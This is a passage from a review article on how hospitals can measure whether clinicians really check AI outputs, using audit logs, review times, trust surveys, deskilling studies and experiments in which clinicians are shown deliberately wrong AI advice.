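Whether a review meets the limit also depends on the rule for counting time. Dr M spent 184 seconds between seeing the AI result and accepting it, but two of the four rules in the table put the active time below 60 seconds. A hospital could clear or investigate the same radiologist for the same decision, depending on a setting in its software. A better limit would be based on the length and difficulty of the material and on how long careful clinicians take to check similar cases.

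### Prompt responses to sepsis alerts

The link between response time and patient outcomes is better known in sepsis care, where delay can be fatal. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts hospital staff to patients who may be developing sepsis and asks them to enter an evaluation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system screened 469,419 encounters at five hospitals and generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within one hour and 73% within three. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

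In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes their study as covering more than 590,000 encounters. The mortality comparison involved a far smaller group, patients with sepsis whose alert came before they had received antibiotics.

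A link between response time and deaths would be useful evidence for a surrogate measure, since hospitals can log response times easily and everybody cares about deaths. But the link in the study by Adams and colleagues may not be causal, because nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. A doctor may respond late because the ward is overwhelmed, the symptoms are unusual or the patient has several other serious illnesses, each of which can itself raise the risk of death. Staff may also respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, which could make fast responses look less beneficial. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but records rarely capture everything that a nurse or doctor notices at the bedside. Kirchhoff and colleagues note that logs show exposure and response but do not establish causality without a suitable study design.

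This result is also limited as evidence about oversight because all the patients in the comparison had sepsis, so clinicians who confirmed an alert quickly were accepting a correct output. The mortality figure does not measure how well clinicians dismissed false alarms, even though they did not confirm sepsis for 62% of the alerts they evaluated.

Rewarding prompt action on a weaker tool's alerts could do harm. The 2025 review reports that when outside researchers tested the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who acted on every alert within minutes would pursue about seven false alarms for each real case.

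Later research has mostly tested the alert systems rather than the speed of the response. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies had examined outcomes in real care. In one of the three, a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial is stronger evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, although giving antibiotics sooner is also a surrogate, in this case for survival.

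*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). This result also concerns whether a hospital has an alert system rather than how quickly staff respond, and the studies included older types of alert. A trial of response time could send reminders to a random half of the staff who have not yet answered an alert. If their patients did better, the hospital would have better grounds for thinking that faster responses improve outcomes.

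### Opened sources and eye movements

Whether the clinician opened the evidence behind an output is closer to checking than elapsed time is. For each accepted output, a hospital can ask whether the same clinician had opened the relevant scan, laboratory result or transcript beforehand:

source-opening rate = accepted outputs whose source the clinician opened first / all accepted outputs

If a doctor accepts a warning about kidney function without seeing the blood result anywhere, the doctor can't have verified the warning. A record that the doctor never opened the result is therefore stronger evidence of inadequate review than a short review time. But this holds only if the log covers every place where the doctor might have seen the result, including a phone or a colleague's screen.

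An opened source is weaker evidence of review, because a doctor can open a file with one click and not read it. The rate at which doctors open sources is also useless as a measure when the software opens them automatically. In radiology, the images are already on the screen for nearly every examination, so the rate would be close to 100% for both careful and careless readers. Doctors can also catch errors without opening the source. For example, a doctor checking a drafted note can remember that the patient has stopped taking a tablet it lists, without opening the transcript.

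The measure may be most informative for uses in between, such as an AI summary of a long record. If the summary includes a penicillin allergy, the hospital can see whether the doctor opened the allergy entry before relying on the summary. For each tool, hospitals would have to choose which source documents to count, and include only those that a reasonable check requires. Otherwise, a clinician could raise the rate by opening everything.

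Eye tracking adds to what a log records by using a camera to capture where on the screen a person looks. It can show that a radiologist never looked at the part of a scan that the AI had marked, or that a doctor's eyes moved along every line of a draft even though the doctor never clicked the mouse. It would also show where Dr M was looking while the log recorded no activity.

People can look directly at something without noticing it, so eye tracking can't confirm that they detected it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules (small growths). The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. The experiment did not involve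 AI, and the radiologists were looking for something else.

Eye tracking also requires equipment at each workstation and constant recording of staff, so it suits experiments better than routine monitoring. Screen recordings are easier to obtain. Stanford's system already made them for technical support, and Sinha and colleagues could use them without an observer in the room affecting people's behavior. However, the hospital stored each recording for only 14 days.

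### Missing outputs, missing people and legal duties

Review times and source-opening rates depend on a complete log, and logs are often incomplete. The most serious omission is the AI output. If a hospital logs that a doctor viewed a risk score but not what the score was, nobody can later judge whether the doctor should have overridden it. The problem is worse when a score updates every few minutes or the supplier changes the model.

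Kirchhoff and colleagues want each record to include the software version, a timestamp that nobody can alter, and identifiers that link the output to the user and the patient's visit. For language models, they also suggest recording which sources the model retrieved. Because full prompts and answers may contain sensitive information, they would let hospitals keep redacted samples or coded identifiers instead. However, a reviewer can't reconstruct a wrong sentence from a coded identifier alone.

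Work outside the main record system is another gap. The Stanford comparison did not cover the record's phone and tablet apps, and the screen recordings missed internet searches and documents that clinicians opened elsewhere. Emergency physicians spend much of their time on a trackboard, a shared overview of patients and pending results. According to *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, the activity log can't be used to estimate that time.

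Shared screens cause errors in the audit log about who checked the AI output. On a ward round, a junior doctor may be signed in to a computer on wheels while a consultant and a pharmacist read the output over the junior's shoulder. If the consultant spots a mistake and tells the junior to override it, the override appears under the junior's name. A mistake that all three miss appears as one failed check instead of three.

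Hospitals may also struggle to use the data they have. *Big brother or big opportunity* (2025), a study at 16 organisations, found that participants had limited access to log data and little training in using it. It also found mistrust, which is understandable because a tool for studying workload can also be used to monitor staff.

The EU's AI Act will require some logging, but not a record of how well clinicians check a system's output. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act gives a detailed list of the minimum to be logged only for certain remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no equivalent list for tools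 that analyse X-rays or predict sepsis, so a supplier could comply without recording whether a doctor opened the source image.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, the same minimum that applies to hospitals. That is long enough to investigate a wrong drug dose that caused harm the next day, but it may be too short for a cancer that the AI and the radiologist both missed, which may come to light only a year or more later. By then, the log of that review may no longer exist unless the hospital chose to keep it longer or another law required it to.

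## Questionnaires, working conditions and unaided skill

Edit counts and audit logs record what a clinician did, but they don't show whether the clinician could have caught an error. A doctor who trusts the tool completely, has half a minute per case, or can no longer read the scan alone will probably catch few errors. Hospitals can use questionnaires to ask clinicians how much they trust the tool, estimate the time available per case from workloads, and test skill by having clinicians work without the AI.

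### Asking clinicians about trust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used trust scale in 2000. It has twelve statements about an automated system, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Some statements are negative, such as "I am wary of the system", and others are positive, such as "The system is reliable". Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the negative statements and average all twelve, so a higher score means more trust. In other surveys, clinicians report how confident they are in their decisions, whether they would use the tool again, or how often they check its output.

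The right level of trust depends on how accurate the tool is. An average trust score of 6 may be reasonable for a tool that is right 99% of the time but too high for one that is right 70% of the time. If the score rises after a training course, a hospital can't tell from the score alone whether its clinicians have become better informed or more complacent.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 57 measured trust. Of those 57, 41 relied at least partly on surveys of clinicians, 17 observed behaviour such as overrides, and only six checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness. Trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI rose in 28 of the 57, but Strong and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that clinicians relied on the AI appropriately. The studies measured trust in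 too many different ways to show how far, or even in which direction, stated trust differs from actual reliance. A questionnaire score therefore cannot provide an estimate of the detection rate d.

In some of the reviewed studies, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the AI make a mistake, even though the tool was still performing within its expected range. A low trust score might therefore reflect one memorable error, and the clinicians might start rejecting good output.

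Survey questions are more useful when their answers can be checked. For example, a hospital could ask clinicians how many of the tool's next 100 outputs they expect to be wrong, then compare their guesses with the error rate in a reviewed sample. If they guess two and the sample suggests twelve, they trust the tool too much. Clinicians who guess the error rate correctly may still be unable to identify which outputs are wrong.

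Answers to questions about checking are easier to interpret but less credible. A doctor whose employer asks "Do you review every draft before signing?" has a reason to say yes, and may sincerely overestimate how often they do. Stated intentions can be just as unreliable. In Slight and colleagues' study, doctors who said they would monitor a patient often didn't order the tests in time. Strong and colleagues recommend using trust ratings alongside observed behaviour and tests of whether clinicians rely on the tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. On their own, questionnaires are better suited to finding out why clinicians dislike or misuse a tool.

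### Four conditions for a real check

Working conditions are easier to verify than attitudes. A 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen names four things that clinicians need before their judgement can protect patients. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a summary of the commentary, these are knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital could count something for each:

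| Condition | Possible count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Share of users who can name the tool's intended patients and its main known weaknesses | Whether they remember this in a busy clinic |
| Time | Minutes available per output, divided by minutes a careful check takes | Whether they spend the time on checking |
| Authority | Share of overrides that need a senior's approval or a written defence | Informal pressure to agree |
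| Ability to intervene | Time from deciding to reject an output to stopping its effect | Whether anyone notices the error |

Clinicians can learn only what the developer discloses about an AI system. Developers disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, according to the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, cited in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Doctors therefore often can't find out whether a tool was tested on patients like theirs. Where information exists, training may help. Strong and colleagues found that studies with targeted training reported better diagnostic performance and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices.

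Authority depends partly on how hard it is to exercise, as it did for the endocrinologist who had to justify overriding the AI's cancer warning. Dennstädt and colleagues add that overseers need both the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system. A radiologist who can reject one output but cannot get a faulty tool switched off has only some of that power.

Averaging the four counts into one score would be a mistake. The lowest count is more informative, because strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another. A night-shift doctor may understand the tool, have ten minutes to spare and be able to cancel its order with one click, but the wrong order may still go through if hospital policy forbids overriding it without a consultant and none is available.

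### How much checking fits into the day

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to quantify. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) states that American primary-care physicians typically handle about 150 inbox messages in 1.5 hours a day. That leaves about 36 seconds to read each message, look anything up and answer it.

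Suppose an AI tool drafts the replies. At 240 words a minute, and about six characters per word, the time needed just to read depends heavily on how long the drafts are:

| | Length of reply (characters) | Seconds to read message and reply | Seconds left of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the clinicians' own replies | 162 | 16 | 20 |
| As long as the AI-expanded replies | 1,243 | 61 | None |

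The lengths are medians from Liu and colleagues' data, and both rows assume a patient message of 210 characters, the median at their hospital. The longer replies came from an online platform, where they had GPT-3.5 turn doctors' answers into fuller, more empathetic paragraphs. A doctor with drafts of that length would run out of time before opening the patient's record. With the shorter drafts, the doctor would have about 20 seconds to check a dose or test result, which is tight but sometimes enough.

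The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how many outputs clinicians can check:

largest share checked = time available / (number of outputs × time per check)

If a proper check takes 60 seconds, the doctor can check at most 5,400 / (150 × 60) = 60% of the drafts, and only by spending no time on the others. If errors are spread evenly across the drafts and nobody catches errors in unchecked drafts, d can't exceed 60% either. The hospital can calculate this limit before it switches the tool on.

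But some messages need almost no thought. If 50 of the 150 take ten seconds each, the doctor can spend 49 seconds on each of the other 100. A sensible doctor also spends more time on a message about chest pain than on one about parking. If errors are concentrated in messages that look risky, the doctor may catch more than 60% of them. The limit is a reason to examine a workload more closely, and is decisive only when the shortfall is large.

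Ample time doesn't show that anyone checked the drafts. A doctor with three minutes per draft may use them to phone a relative, catch up on test results or go home earlier. Review time from the audit log can reveal some of this, but the log can't reliably distinguish an idle screen from someone reading without clicking. The time budget is most useful for showing that a promised safeguard can't work as described.

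### Performance when the AI is off

A clinician with enough time and authority must also be able to recognise the AI's errors. One sign of that ability is performance without the AI, which may decline if clinicians get used to its help. Researchers call this decline deskilling.

The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. As part of a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the tool in place. All 19 endoscopists had performed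 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Unlike d, it does not concern wrong AI outputs.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate on AI-free days fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. It fell at all four centres, and the association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. In the later period the rate with AI was 25.3%, so a comparison within that period alone would suggest that AI helped, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors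 whose unaided performance had already declined. The same problem affects any unaided baseline that a hospital measures after its staff have used a tool for months.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI and no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired.

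This criticism is important but may be overstated, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. If those patients filled the empty screening slots, the doctors may have been no busier than before. But they would have seen a different mix of patients, and the researchers couldn't fully adjust for that because the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

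It is also unclear how much harm the missed growths would have done. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was practically unchanged at 0.06 per examination. This is mildly reassuring, but the study was too small to rule out a change in such an uncommon finding.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

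| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible, because when researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline among the Polish doctors could then be a temporary drop in attention. In support of this, Budzyń and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors' eyes moved less during AI-assisted colonoscopy, and in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

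The Norwegian result doesn't rule out some deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. The trial also excluded polyps under five millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might miss first. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

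A temporary drop in attention would be almost as worrying for oversight as a permanent loss of skill, because a hospital needs its doctors to notice what the tool misses while they are using it. It helps little if they recover six months after the tool is removed.

Measurements of unaided performance are also too imprecise for judging individual doctors. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 colonoscopies each before AI was introduced. A doctor who finds adenomas in 12 of 42 patients has a detection rate of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 44%. Budzyń and colleagues caution against relying on their results for individual doctors.

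Even a precise measure of unaided skill would cover all cases, whereas oversight depends on the few that the tool gets wrong. A doctor who is worse than the AI on average can still catch many of its errors if the two find different things difficult. Good oversight is unlikely if unaided skill is very poor on the kinds of case where the tool fails. But good skill does not prove that the clinician uses it, since even an excellent endoscopist may defer to the tool whenever it is on. Unaided skill also does not measure the ability to notice that a tool has stopped working properly, which physicians lacked in an experiment with a failing tool.

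### Measuring the clinician or the organisation

Several critics of clinician oversight think it seems odd to measure the doctor if time, training and authority largely decide whether a check can work, since the hospital controls all three. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The idea comes from engineering, and in medicine it assumes that already stretched clinicians can both care for patients and reliably correct a complex algorithm.

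Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a viewpoint in *The Lancet*. According to Pakenham-Walsh's summary, *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they call such oversight symbolic, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the output. They add that a single reviewer may miss harms to particular groups of patients. They want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability.

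Price's objection is more practical. He describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked at the hospital where developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's environment instead of signs of the disease. A doctor who reads one X-ray at a time has little chance of discovering this.

Suppose a tool's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A doctor who sees 20 outputs a week will then see about two errors instead of one, a change that could easily be due to chance even if the doctor recognises every error. Fifty such doctors will see about 100 errors instead of 50, and the hospital should add these up because the increase is hard to miss in the total.

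The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* divides human involvement into four "loops". In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build and refine the tool. In the clinical loop, someone accepts, changes or overrides its output. The governance loop covers decisions about what to deploy and on what evidence, and the learning loop covers monitoring the tool and managing updates. Measures of individual clinicians cover only the clinical loop. For the others, a hospital could count the tools it tested on its own patients before approving them, the months since it last audited each tool's accuracy, and the days between the first report of a fault and a decision to suspend use.

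Such counts are also surrogates, and a committee that approves every tool can still have perfect attendance and complete minutes. Smaller hospitals may also lack the staff to do this work. Price notes that many can't test AI locally without turning to their clinicians, the people this work was meant to relieve.

The main reply to these critics is that somebody at the bedside can see things that nobody else can. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* gives clinicians' situational awareness and experience as reasons why AI can't currently replace them. The article gives little evidence for this, but it's easy to think of cases. The family doctor whose patient had stopped taking a tablet heard her say so. Once the doctor signs the draft, the record contains the error, and an auditor who compares the note with the medication list may find that they agree. The endocrinologist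 holding the probe can look at the thyroid nodule from another angle. Price himself says that part of clinicians' role is to adjust for factors specific to the situation.

In the short term, he proposes giving clinicians clear and limited oversight roles. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test whether AI works safely with little clinical supervision, with experts auditing random samples afterwards. Such audits are a good way to estimate how often a tool errs, but they usually come too late to help a patient whose note was wrong.

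A hospital can reasonably measure how often its doctors miss a stopped tablet or a drug dose that contradicts the result on the screen, provided they have time to look. It shouldn't hold them responsible for noticing that a model performs worse on images from one type of scanner. If it records every uncaught error as a clinician's failure, it will probably respond with more training when it needs monitoring or a different tool.

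### What researchers have evaluated

Regulators expect human oversight to prevent harm, but researchers have mostly measured narrower outcomes. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 (86%) reported positive results on their chosen outcomes. These outcomes were usually short-term, such as accuracy or time on a single task, and relatively few studies measured the effects on patients. The 86% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often clinicians and AI work safely together.

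In their review of work up to October 2025, Strong and colleagues identify a persistent gap between the oversight expected under governance frameworks and what studies test. Researchers mentioned accountability in 27 studies and patient safety in 31, but rarely built either into the main evaluation. In eleven studies they proposed ways for clinicians to contest or override outputs as part of routine use, and in six they proposed continued monitoring for a decline in the tool's performance. Few of the included studies mentioned deskilling.

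The research also concentrates on the outputs that are easiest to score. Eighty-eight of the 140 studies concerned diagnostic interpretation, where an image often has a known right answer. Only 11 concerned administration and documentation, although all 11 required a clinician, pharmacist or medical coder to review and sign off the AI's output. Strong and colleagues warn that this kind of work can create hidden checking tasks and encourage passive approval. Hospitals also have the fewest reference standards for it.

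## Experiments that show clinicians wrong AI output

Clinicians with enough time and good unaided skill can catch errors, but that doesn't show how many they do catch. To measure this, researchers collect cases with known right answers, attach a wrong AI output to some of them, and record the share of wrong outputs that clinicians override. This share is the detection rate, d. Because the researchers chose the errors, they don't have to search for them afterwards, which is the laborious part of measuring d in real notes.

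A good experiment also includes correct outputs, to measure the false override rate f, and a measure of how hard the cases are without the AI. Such an experiment measures checking far more directly than edit rates or review times do. But it involves no real patients, and clinicians may check differently when a real patient is involved.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI tool. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 of them (37.5%) were medical students in their final year. Another 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. Everyone read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had edited its answers by hand so that it got worse with each block of ten recordings:

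| Block | AI answers right | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the waveform on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened first and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Schlicker and colleagues expected that having to answer first would protect people from wrong advice.

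Average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the last block, participants who had judged first scored 52.08%, and those who had seen the AI's answer first scored 64.58%. The researchers had expected the reverse.

In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and only two answers were possible, so participants were right exactly when they overrode the AI. Accuracy in that block is therefore also the detection rate, d, which was about 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The last block contained no right outputs, so it can't be used to calculate f, but the first block gives a range. It had nine right outputs and one wrong one, so an accuracy of 81.45% means that participants overrode between about 10% and 21% of the right outputs, depending on how many of them caught the single error. Guessing would have meant overriding about half of the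 right outputs.

The participants who judged first also provided an unaided baseline. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not change significantly from block to block, so tiredness and harder recordings probably explain little of the decline. In the last three blocks, accuracy with the AI was below this baseline, as people who heard a murmur correctly gave up their answer because the AI disagreed.

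However, judging first may not be harmful. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts the 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap in the last block at about −2 to 27 points, which includes zero. The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit from judging first than it is for harm. Many experiments ask for a first opinion, which could make everyday oversight look better than it is, but this experiment showed no sign of that.

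Participants also differed from one another more than chance would explain. With ten recordings each and an average of 58%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points in the last block, and the actual figure was 25. Some people were evidently better at resisting wrong advice, but ten recordings each were too few to identify them reliably. A person who caught six of ten errors has a d of 60%, with a confidence interval from about 31% to 83%.

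Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the tool had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. A doctor can therefore override more than half of a tool's errors without ever concluding that the tool is broken. In practice, reaching that conclusion matters more than overriding individual errors, because it leads a hospital to switch the tool off.

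Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt their own hearing before they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the tool, even though those answers had not become less accurate. If they are right, telling hospital staff a tool's validation results may make them slower to notice when the tool fails.

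The tool's failure in the last block was also unusual. It was wrong every time on a yes-or-no question, so anyone who noticed could get the right answer by reversing its answer. The mismatched pictures appeared in the same block, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

### Flawed drafts and flawed diagnoses

The results for drafted text are worse. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, a detection rate of about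 33%.

For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed the error. That minimum is barely below the average miss rate, so the four errors must have been about equally hard to catch, and one impossible item can't explain the low d. Only one physician dealt with all four errors. That physician may have been unusually careful, but if every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would still be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four.

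Ninety per cent of the same physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. A hospital that relied on a questionnaire would have concluded that there was no problem.

Both f and an unaided baseline are hard to define for this task. Physicians edit correct drafts for style, so an edit to a correct draft isn't necessarily a false override. A physician who writes a reply from scratch is very unlikely to invent the false statement a draft contained, but might well leave out a warning that the draft also left out.

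Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

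Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given advice with errors in three of the six cases, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

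Physicians were free to ignore the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. Those who never looked couldn't be misled, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect. A count of caught errors can also include physicians who avoided a wrong recommendation only because they didn't read it.

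Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the 14-point gap between the groups does not measure only the harm from bad advice. A physician who would miss a diagnosis alone, but gets it right with good advice and misses it with bad advice, widens the gap. So does a physician who would be right alone but abandons the correct diagnosis because of bad advice. Only the second physician would have done better without the AI.

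*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy in a similar trial with 72 physicians, in which the output from ChatGPT-5.1 again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

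The improvement doesn't show that the physicians became more vigilant. The other models did part of the checking, because a red light marked which recommendation to distrust. The errors may also have been easy for those models to catch. The researchers had inserted them deliberately, and there is no reason to expect a model from another company to share an error that a person wrote. It may well share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, for example because both were trained on the same outdated guideline, and the light could then be green despite the mistake.

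### Wrong suggestions on scans

The best known of the earlier experiments with wrong advice on images is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023). Radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, while seeing an AI suggestion. Sánchez reports that 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. On those 12 mammograms, inexperienced readers chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

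These percentages may be lower than d because the scale has more than two categories, so a reader could reject the AI's category and still choose a wrong one. The ranking by experience is still informative, as is the poor result among the most experienced readers. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch says the researchers had expected the AI to influence inexperienced readers but were surprised that it also affected highly experienced ones.

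AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which median sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find. Readers also looked at fewer points and for less time. Together with the missed cancers, this fits the idea that they had left part of the search to the AI.

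### Learning from outcomes that a tool is wrong

In all these experiments, the evidence against a wrong output is in the case itself. Clinicians can also discover that a tool is unreliable from what happens to their patients afterwards. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians recruited online.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups recovered at the same rate. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

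| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

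When the drug worked, physicians withheld it from almost half of the patients with the unfavourable label, who would have benefited as much as those with the favourable label. When the drug did not work, they still gave it to most patients with the favourable label and rated it as fairly effective.

The physicians had limited evidence against the labels. In the experiment with the useless drug, a typical physician treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 "lowly sensitive" ones. With so few patients, a difference of 30 percentage points between the two recovery rates could easily arise by chance, so a physician who saw equal recovery could not rule out that the labels were partly right. Vinas and colleagues also accept that someone who knows nothing about the disease may be reasonable to defer to a classification. But neither point justifies a rating of 67.6 for a drug that did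 nothing, since a typical physician could compare about 35 treated patients with 25 untreated ones.

Not all of that overrating is due to the AI. People tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the experiments had no group without labels for comparison. The labels did clearly create a gap of about 20 points between two identical groups of patients. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels that were not attributed to an AI. Physicians may therefore have trusted the classification regardless of its source.

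In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither answer predicted how strongly the labels influenced their treatment decisions. This is further evidence against using a trust questionnaire instead of observing what people do.

### What clinicians would have decided without the AI

To tell how many wrong answers clinicians copied from the AI, researchers need to know how often clinicians make the same mistakes when they can't see its output.

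*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compares consultations in which physicians saw an AI assistant's diagnostic suggestions with consultations in which they didn't. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from a language model. The assistant listened to every consultation, but it showed the physician its suggestions in only 140 of them, chosen at random. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

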